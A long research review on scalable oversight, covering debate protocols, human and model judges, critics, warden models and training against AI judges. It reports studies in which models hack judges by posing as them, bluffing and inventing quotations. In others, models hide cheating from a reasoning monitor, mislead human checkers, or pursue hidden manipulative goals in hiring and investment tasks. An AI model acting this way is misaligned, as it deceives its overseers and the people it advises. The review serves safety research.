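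UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* examines a similar assumption in debate, that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions but nobody knows which ones. According to the post, this share depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 4% of the questions they normally meet, but a machine could steer the process towards unusual questions that they get wrong much more often. A single prover could do the same wherever its earlier answers affect what it asks later.

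How often people are wrong is also hard to measure when there are no known right answers. One suggestion in the discussion under the post is to have teams of experts spend much longer on some of the questions. Another is to require as much tolerance of error as possible without making the system useless. This would give a workable number but wouldn't show that it is safe.

UK AISI proposes a debate in which the opponent may overrule people's answers to a small share of questions, so that a claim can win only if it survives that many errors. A saved copy of the opponent decides which answers to overrule, and the judge restores that copy before each question to keep its decisions consistent. But the opponent could use all its overrides on the few questions that matter for one claim, which would defeat many true claims. The proposal also reintroduces a second machine.

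Even an honest model must predict people's answers almost perfectly to pass. In the theory, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but people disagree with each other and change their minds. If the model's prediction matches the answer 99% of the time, it has an 80% chance of passing 22 checks and a 47% chance of passing 76. The judge could allow a few mismatches but would then need more samples.

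### Contracts, legal reviews and other real tasks

Chen and colleagues also use the example of a legal contract, but their protocol doesn't suit it, because every passage has to be right. If one of a contract's 1,000 clauses is bad, a model can make the contract appear faultless by giving one false answer, which 22 random checks would find only 2.2% of the time. If more than 100 clauses were bad, the same checks would catch the model more than 90% of the time.

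They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps against scattered human mistakes, but a dishonest model can concentrate its false answers on one clause. If five people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, the model has to falsify three answers out of 5,000, or 0.06%. With 101 people per clause, it has to falsify 51 out of 101,000, or about 0.05%. No general recipe could make every computation tolerate a fixed share of wrong answers without making it enormously longer, because the protocol would then contradict the impossibility result.

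In the October paper's example, a model looks for broken laws in a company's records. How well its conclusion withstands false answers depends on the law. A single email may prove that the company fixed prices, and the model could hide it with one false answer. A claim that the company underpaid women across thousands of similar jobs would survive many scattered errors. But if counting alone would settle that claim, the judge can sample the jobs directly.

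That leaves tasks with several stages in which no single answer matters much. People's answers might decide which of 10,000 medical studies to include in a review, then which results to take from each, and how much weight to give them. Mistakes about a few studies would usually change the conclusion very little, and the judge couldn't easily get the final result by sampling alone. A legal review may also have several stages, but if an early answer decides which legal test applies, falsifying that one answer could reverse the verdict.

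In all these cases, unlike in doubly-efficient debate, someone must first write down exactly how the answers to small questions lead to the result, because the judge's software checks the model's record against that procedure. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a judge could check a single model on a task that nobody knows how to carry out, and which realistic tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

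## How accurately judges decide with debates, critiques and explanations

The theorems behind these protocols take the judge's accuracy on small questions as given. Experimenters have tried to measure it by using questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. Each question usually comes with two possible answers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. Many experimenters also compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one person or machine argues for a single answer and the judge may ask questions. That answer is often picked at random, in which case a judge who always believes the consultant is also right half the time.

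### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The first results with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question about it and another for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments didn't help judges who hadn't read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges did about equally well with the arguments and without them.

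*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result with longer debates and checkable quotations. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, argued about science fiction stories that the judge couldn't see. In each turn a debater could quote up to 250 characters of the story, and the software highlighted real quotations so that the judge could recognize them. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

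The judges could be sure that the quoted words were in the story, but if another passage changed what those words meant, they could find out only if the opponent quoted it. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of them, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after a change of mind. When OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were no more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

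Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that stronger models did help judges in a similar set-up with hidden stories. Selecting the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness made judges more accurate, but a more persuasive consultant made them less accurate because they believed it more often, whether or not it was right.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges and added questions on mathematics, code, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's answer was picked at random. But when the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The benefit in the earlier experiments therefore seems to have come more from giving judges evidence they lacked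 than from helping them assess evidence they already had.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither side had a hidden text. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a technology, read a debate about the two, and chose again. One pair was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable.

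The honest debater said that Concorde had entered service in 1976 and that the ban had kept it off profitable American routes. The other debater replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The researchers had told participants not to look anything up, so those who had never heard of Concorde couldn't confirm that it flew and could only decide which side sounded more likely to be right.

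| What participants did | Number | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58%, 68% |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57%, 73% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53%, 57% |
| Read a debate, then had their votes combined by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | 58%, 68% |

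In the main experiment, debate corrected 19 of 92 people and misled 4. Consultancy corrected 16 of 80 and misled 18, yet it raised people's confidence the most. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people and consultancy doesn't.

The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but its final score is low. The group gave 53 right answers out of 92, only slightly better than guessing, which would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The group had started below 50% partly because about half of its members held a false general belief about the technology, such as that no reliable supersonic aircraft had ever existed. Only 20% of these people chose the true statement before the debate and 44% did afterward, so most were still wrong. The nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy would arise by chance about one time in four in groups this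 small.

Judges' confidence only partly predicted their accuracy. Of the people who read debates in the main experiment or in a later one with group discussion, 61% were right. About a quarter of all these readers were at least 85% confident, and 75% of that confident group were right.

The third row of the table shows whether corrections carry over to related questions. After the debate on 1970s policy, for example, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was higher than before the debate, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Carro and colleagues point out that people did about as well on the related question as others did on the question debated. But that comparison had a margin of error of about 14 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a large drop. People who already held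 the true general belief did slightly worse on the related question than on the first one.

In the experiment with the highest score, the researchers formed groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate and combined their individual answers, giving more weight to those who were more confident. Reading the debates raised the number of groups with the right answer from 33 to 47 out of 72. Under a simple majority vote, the number rose from 31 to 45, so the weighting gave only two more correct groups. The groups improved by 19 percentage points, compared with about 13 for their individual members. When other participants discussed a debate in a chat room, the discussion added nothing to what they had gained from reading it.

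The results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and that of Google's much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training, which left little for debate to add.

Discussion among copies of the same model could lower accuracy. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority tended to join the majority whether or not it was right, and requiring all three to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges that used different models and personas.

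### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people had firm views. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about it and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued one side or both, and cited sources.

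Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over the same number of consultancies. Judges with mainstream beliefs accounted for most of the difference, ending at 71% accuracy after debates and 56% after consultancies. Sceptics ended at 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the consultancies, a single advisor often changed the judge's mind, and did so more often when arguing for the right answer. When the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended up wrong in 51% of 140 consultancies. When the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge switched in 75% of 83 consultancies.

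The judges' confidence was not much use either. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone states and the actual outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that, and 0.335 after consultancies, considerably worse.

The consultants in these experiments were wrong half the time by design, whereas real assistants are usually right and people know it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied judges who believed the model was probably right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

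In one study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also had a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. People with this list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

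The research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. One freelancer reasoned that the AI's answer had to be correct because nothing had specifically disputed it. A beginner in surgery or evidence law will often find nothing that disputes a wrong answer, so beginners who reason this way would accept many wrong answers. GPT-4's list didn't help much, since experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer when GPT-4 had got the question wrong. The research was still of some use, because people moved less towards the model's wrong answers than towards its right ones.

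A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes an experiment in which 192 people could question the model GPT-3.5 as much as they liked. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone, which was wrong on one of each person's four questions. People correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, but they gave wrong answers to about 100 of the 576 that it had got right.

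Some participants checked the model's claims. In 40 of the 72 cases, they got the model to contradict itself or worked out the right answer by combining its replies to different questions. In another 20, the model had simply given the right answer in conversation. Half of all participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This half deferred to the model less and did better on the questions it got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

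These results are less encouraging than those in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), where people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than either the model or the people alone. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people were most accurate when they asked the model nothing. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. A person and a model can do better together this way without either checking the other, but only while the person knows things the model doesn't. People may instead have asked the model more about harder questions, which could also explain the pattern. The pattern didn't appear in questions about long stories.

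### Explanations that make errors convincing

Most explanations in the studies that Fok and Weld collected didn't let people verify the answer. A short puzzle is a fairer test, because it contains all the information needed to solve it and a person could in principle follow the reasoning. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles and questions of this kind, mostly about physics and probability. Each participant discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

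Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation. By the end, they accepted advice 67% of the time from a model that had always been right and 21% of the time from one that had always been wrong. Participants who never learned the right answers failed to notice that the model was unreliable. The model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%.

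True claims were easier to argue for only when people were already very confident in their own answer. A conversation with a model was much more persuasive than its answer alone, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. In a comparison where participants did get feedback, they followed advice from models 83% of the time and advice from other people 65%. Someone who supervises a machine on questions that nobody else can answer gets no feedback, and neither did the people who trusted the unreliable model.

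Explanations can mislead model judges too. *When does debate help a weak judge?* includes a test on mathematics problems in which a 20-billion-parameter model judged solutions by a 120-billion-parameter model from the same family. The researchers scored the judge from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after the larger model explained and defended its solution (consultancy), and 0.746 when a critic was added (debate). Debate beat consultancy only because consultancy had made the judge worse, and the judge did just as well without any arguments.

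### Critiques as claims to check or as testimony

A critique is often easier to check than an explanation, because it can point to a specific fault. Critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries in a study by William Saunders and colleagues, and in code in a study by Nat McAleese and colleagues, both cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The models sometimes also reported problems that weren't there. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced work that was harder to criticise.

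Elasky and colleagues studied when a critique helps a weak model judge a stronger one. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution to a problem, and another copy wrote a critique that agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. Neither copy was assigned a position to defend. The weaker model then decided whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

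With three of the five pairs of models, judges were 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate when there was a critic than when the solver alone argued for its solution. The other two pairs showed no clear change. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, which matters in training because a model rewarded for bad work learns to produce more of it.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. If a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, for example, a judge can work through the program with that input. A judge can instead treat a critique as testimony, summarising what each side said and going with whichever seems more authoritative. The researchers read samples of the judges' reasoning to see which approach they took.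 The judge with 20 billion parameters did its own working in 82% of the sampled correct verdicts from consultancies, but in only 31% of those from debates.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the judge in one of the successful pairs appeared to verify claims for itself, doing its own working in 98% of the correct verdicts after debates. But its recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect the judge was often "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, even though they had told it to check everything for itself.

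The 98% covers only correct verdicts, so it leaves out every case in which the judge wrongly accepted the critic's mistake. A judge can also write out its own working and still be swayed by the critic's conclusion. Recall may drop partly because the problems are harder, since critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. Judges and critics from the same model family may also miss the same errors. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving judges deliberately false critiques of easy problems.

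Another way to stop a judge from deferring to the critic is to show the judge only one step of the work, which researchers call *factored evaluation*. The 2020 experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite used this method, and the combined verdicts were unreliable. Occasional slips would also make judges reject many valid arguments, as in the conference organiser's long reviews. Ignoring single rejections would fix this, but it would let through arguments with only one bad step.

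### Machines that agree among themselves

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models try to settle their dispute before a much weaker model, the judge, gives the verdict. The method borrows from human mediation. The models look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. In each turn, a model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns.

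The researchers tested this method on 620 difficult questions from expert-level exams that one of the two models had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% after ordinary debates, a gain of 12.9 percentage points. The gain was 4.3 points for one pair of models and 21.3 for the other.

Debate looks very weak compared with choosing between the two models' answers at random, which would have been right 50% of the time. Judges did better, at 57.0%, when they read separate explanations from the two models without a debate. Always taking the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, better than any of these methods.

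The judges hardly checked answers that the two models agreed on. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607. Jiang and colleagues describe the method as largely insensitive to the judge. Its accuracy depends almost entirely on which model persuades the other. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 64% of the time before it discussed them with GPT-4o. Afterwards the judges were right about 38% of the time, so Claude must often have given up a correct answer.

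The researchers call it an "agreement trap" when both models settle on a wrong answer. The researchers assume that the models are honest and try to find the truth. If two dishonest models agreed on a false answer, the judge would have no point of disagreement to examine, whereas in an ordinary debate the judge at least hears an objection.

### A second machine that warns the judge

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to protect people from being persuaded. This warden reads a person's conversation with an AI assistant and privately warns them of possible manipulation. It can't see the assistant's private reasoning or block its messages.

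In an experiment with 120 people, some of the assistants had a hidden goal. In one task, the assistant tried to get the participant to hire the weaker of two candidates. In another, it promoted a fund that earned its broker a high fee but wasn't the best investment. These assistants achieved their hidden goals 65.4% of the time without a warden model and 30.4% of the time with one, even though the warden was weaker than the assistant. The warden's effect was smallest in the hiring task, where it could be due to chance.

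The warden also made people more suspicious of honest assistants. When the assistant had no hidden goal, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden than without. In the hiring task, the warden often misclassified an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to influence the choice. In the investment task, it sometimes treated sound advice to choose the fund with the best expected return as possible manipulation.

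A warning can lead people to check a claim if they have the information to do so. In the investment task, participants could see each fund's fees and its chances of different payoffs, so a warning could prompt them to look at the numbers again. But the success rates don't show how people reached their decisions. Some may have worked out which fund was best, while others may have stopped trusting the assistant because the warden told them to. The second group would be just as easy to mislead if the warden had the hidden goal instead.

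## What happens when machines are trained to win the judge's approval

In most of the experiments with judges, the debaters and advisors did not learn from the verdicts, but developers want to use such verdicts for training. A model answers many questions, the judge accepts some of the answers, and a training program adjusts the model to make answers like the accepted ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model. When the judge is itself a language model, researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

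Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random mistakes to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and its mistakes follow no pattern. Right answers are accepted more often, so the model learns to give them. Now suppose the judge also accepts 95% of answers, right or wrong, that end by saying the result was double-checked. On problems the model can solve only one time in ten, the judge accepts 27% of its answers without that statement and 95% with it. The model will probably learn to add the statement long before it learns to solve the problems.

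*Judge hacking* means winning the judge's approval by exploiting errors like this one rather than by being right. A model can do this without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts.

### Which errors a model learns to exploit

A model can't learn to exploit an error that it never triggers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a test with a judge built to accept every answer that left out the box normally drawn around a final result. One model had first learned to leave out the box occasionally. It began to exploit the loophole at step 150 of training, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A model without that preparation left out the box in only 5 of 76,800 answers and never exploited the loophole. The same flaw in a judge may therefore be harmless with one model and serious with another that writes differently.

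Answers that fool a judge can look ordinary. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that they contained ordinary mistakes, such as arithmetic errors, and that the researchers saw no odd strings of characters. Between training steps 101 and 150, one judge accepted 99.97% of the model's wrong answers that were finished and 97% of those cut off by a length limit.

### Whether a jury is harder to hack

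Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) studied this problem theoretically in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. It also argues that what matters is how the judge performs on the worst claim a debater could reach, not on the average claim.

One proposal is to replace the single judge with a diverse jury. If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time. But the majority is still wrong 20% of the time if the judges all make the same mistakes, no matter how many judges there are.

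Carro and colleagues found signs of both effects in their panels of model judges. They gave some judges a true belief about the technology under debate and others a false one. When every judge was a copy of the same model, going from three judges to seven raised the accuracy of a majority vote only from 53.8% to 56.3%, which could be chance. In discussions among seven copies, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas, where outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. But the debaters in these experiments hadn't learned to beat the panel.

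A jury does much worse once a model trains against it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model's reward depended on satisfying three model judges at once. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, and the model became no better at solving the problems. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which played no part in the training, rose from 56% to 85%, so the four judges evidently shared weaknesses. People with different training and opinions might share fewer weaknesses than four language models do, but a model trained against them could still find any that remained.

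Making a judge commit to its own answer before assessing the model's worked far better than adding judges. In a sample of 128 problems, a judge following this procedure accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. The method worked because the judge could solve the problems itself, so people can't use it for questions that are beyond them.

### Two earlier results with people

The same kind of training can also produce answers that mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used the standard method of training on human feedback for two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing short programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. After the training, people approved more of the answers, but no more of them were correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1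 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. On the reading questions, they picked out or invented supporting evidence. Some of their programs passed the simple tests a person would think to run but failed on other inputs.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) also trained a model to satisfy a judge, and its solutions became easier for people to check. Their *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round of training had three steps:

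1. The researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was right, and used the known answers to correct it.
2. They trained a much larger model in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for right solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. They collected the new solutions, including the wrong ones that had fooled the verifier, and used them to train the verifier again.

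In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a convincing wrong answer could earn as much reward as a right one. In this experiment, the helpful model gained nothing by making a wrong solution convincing. It could do better only by solving more problems correctly or by writing correct solutions that the verifier could more easily tell apart from wrong ones. The sneaky model kept finding weaknesses in the verifier, and the next round of training fixed them, so a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

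People with little time became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions as training went on, although the training had used only the small verifier. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes in checking its solutions as they had before. However, the model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained only to be right.

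This method needs known answers, both to reward the helpful model and to correct the verifier. Developers could train on problems with known answers and hope the clear style carries over to questions nobody can answer. They would also have to trust the model to stay in its helpful role, because people became *less* accurate at checking the sneaky model's solutions over the same period.

### Training a solver and its critic together

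In debate, an opponent is supposed to provide the correction that Kirchner and colleagues got from known answers. Early attempts to train debaters didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success. Its debaters argued about a text that the judge couldn't see, and had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Two experiments from 2026 instead let the model choose its own answer, as it would in actual use, and tested whether training improved that answer.

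In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the simplest version, the model solved a problem and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which replied to the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

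Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy first rose and then fell. The solver had learned to include comments in its solutions written as if they came from the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The solver also took on an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

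With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it no longer posed as the judge. Its best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on a judge's verdicts and training on the right answers. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak.

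The two-percentage-point gain is small and comes from only a handful of training runs, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Developers who don't know the right answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so if they trained without a critic, they wouldn't know when to stop.

Their other results suggest why models learn to hack so easily. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver without a critic increased its reward faster but learned less mathematics that carried over to new problems. They think a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas the skill needed to solve a problem is more specific. If so, a model might learn to fool the judge on a few problems and then do the same everywhere.

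Making solutions look easier to check didn't help. The researchers asked the solver to write short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than without this rule and then fell faster. They also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, and the solver learned to exploit that even sooner.

### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic was also trained to win the judge's approval. In early experiments with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long replies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post with the same title as the paper, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers therefore penalised critiques longer than a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge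 by default unless the rules restrict the players in some such way. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

With the limit in place, the critic pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but it still quibbled over the wording of problems and used capital letters to insist that a solution was wrong. The researchers had told it to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely did by the end. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, the rewards overrode that instruction too, and the solver learned to ignore it and solved problems about as well as before. The researchers note that this is a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead might be much harder to correct than one that had only been told to.

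The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than fifty words. Against this judge, the critic mainly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy considerably, to nearly what the stronger judge had achieved with a single critique, although the solver's replies were also full of capital letters and accusations.

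In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to debate before a much smaller judge, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version of their protocol, the critic spoke twice and had the last word. It learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. After about 50 steps of training, the judge was rejecting more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, also came to reject more correct solutions, but the change was slower.

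A judge hacked like this fails on completeness, since it rejects true claims that an honest solver has defended. Yet the solver kept getting better at mathematics, and with the weaker judge it improved more than a solver trained without a critic. The training method may explain this, because it compares eight attempts at the same problem and favours those that score above the average. If a harsh judge accepts only 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, right solutions still score higher on average.

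Wells and colleagues call these results "signs of life". They show one training run for each version, and they put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting how much it could write.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, critics that didn't learn along with the solver did no better than having no critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, found that improving the critic as well as the solver made no measurable difference on programming, puzzles and formal proofs. But instead of training their models, they generated several replies and kept the one that scored best.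 With this method, a critic can't discover new ways of arguing, whether useful ones or tricks. They also found that when a solver had begun to exploit the judge, adding rounds of debate reduced the problem.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton aren't much troubled by a critic that lies. They compare it to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, the developers use only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. On this view, debate is a way to produce a model whose answers are more often right. It is less useful to someone judging a particular answer, because the critiques that improved the solver include invented quotations and false alarms, which might well lead a judge to reject a correct answer.

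Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit the source's flaws unless something else prevents it. In their experiments, a critic with a word limit was enough to prevent this when the solver worked on competition mathematics. They have not yet tested debate training on tasks without clear right answers, where a judge has less to check answers against.

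### Reasoning that stops matching what the model does

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who supervise them read it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program stop before the tests could run. The model often stated such plans openly in its reasoning. The researchers had a second model read this reasoning, and they lowered the first model's reward when the second found signs of cheating. Under strong pressure of this kind, the first model went on cheating but hid its plans, so anyone reading its reasoning would have thought it was behaving much better.

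Before the penalty, the model's reasoning had been a fairly good guide to when it was cheating. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer writing about cheating, even if it still cheated. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues hid their models' private reasoning from the judge and penalised it only for being in the wrong format.

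The same thing can happen to any constructed representation whose content affects the reward. If a machine is rewarded more for summaries that mention no problems, its summaries may come to mention fewer, whatever is in the document. The representation then fails on fidelity and will mislead even a judge who examines it with perfect care.

Rewards for the right verdict leave other parts of the representation free to vary. Holland and colleagues are therefore concerned about more than a defender's slightly shifted estimates. A debater can often choose among several true arguments that would all win, and decide how to frame and order them. If it has some further aim, it can pick the arguments that also leave the judge with a particular impression about another matter, and a reward based only on the verdict does nothing to discourage this.

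### What a safety case would need from training

The conditions that Buhl and colleagues set for relying on debate form a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The danger they have in mind is that a model doing AI research inside a company might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. Their argument rests on four claims:

- Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
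- At any such point, the model's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
- That share stays small while the model is in use.
- The errors that remain can't add up to a disaster.

Showing that the debaters have stopped improving doesn't establish the first claim, because they may be stuck, or one of them may be avoiding moves that would win. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's rewards levelled off early. When the researchers instead rewarded it for saying correctly whether a solution was right, it learned to do that reasonably well, so debate training hadn't fully drawn out its ability. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it made only slow progress. The judge may have been too stubborn or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, and a critic that can't convince the judge of a true point has more incentive to bluff.

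The second claim requires a protocol that doesn't reward obfuscated arguments, such as prover-estimator debate, and questions whose answers don't depend on tiny errors in their parts. It also requires judges without large systematic errors. Since people can't judge every debate, Buhl and colleagues would have a model imitate human judges during training. Then people may be wrong about the question, and the model may be wrong about what people would say, possibly on purpose. A developer could compare human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but people might do worse in other fields. No one yet knows how small the systematic error has to be. Kenton and colleagues used a model judge without comparing it to people, so their results don't answer either question.

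To support the third claim, the developer would keep training the model while it is in use, with the same debates and rewards. A model that began to behave differently after release would lose reward for it. This works only if the model can't do much harm before the next round of training corrects it.

Buhl and colleagues make that condition precise. Let ρ be the most harm that any one decision can do, *k* the number of decisions the model makes before training corrects it, and *T* the total number of decisions. If the rewards are accurate, the model's total shortfall compared with a well-behaved one grows at most in proportion to ρ*k*√*T*. Quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles this limit, so the average harm per decision falls over time. But if a single decision could be catastrophic, ρ is so large that the limit is useless.

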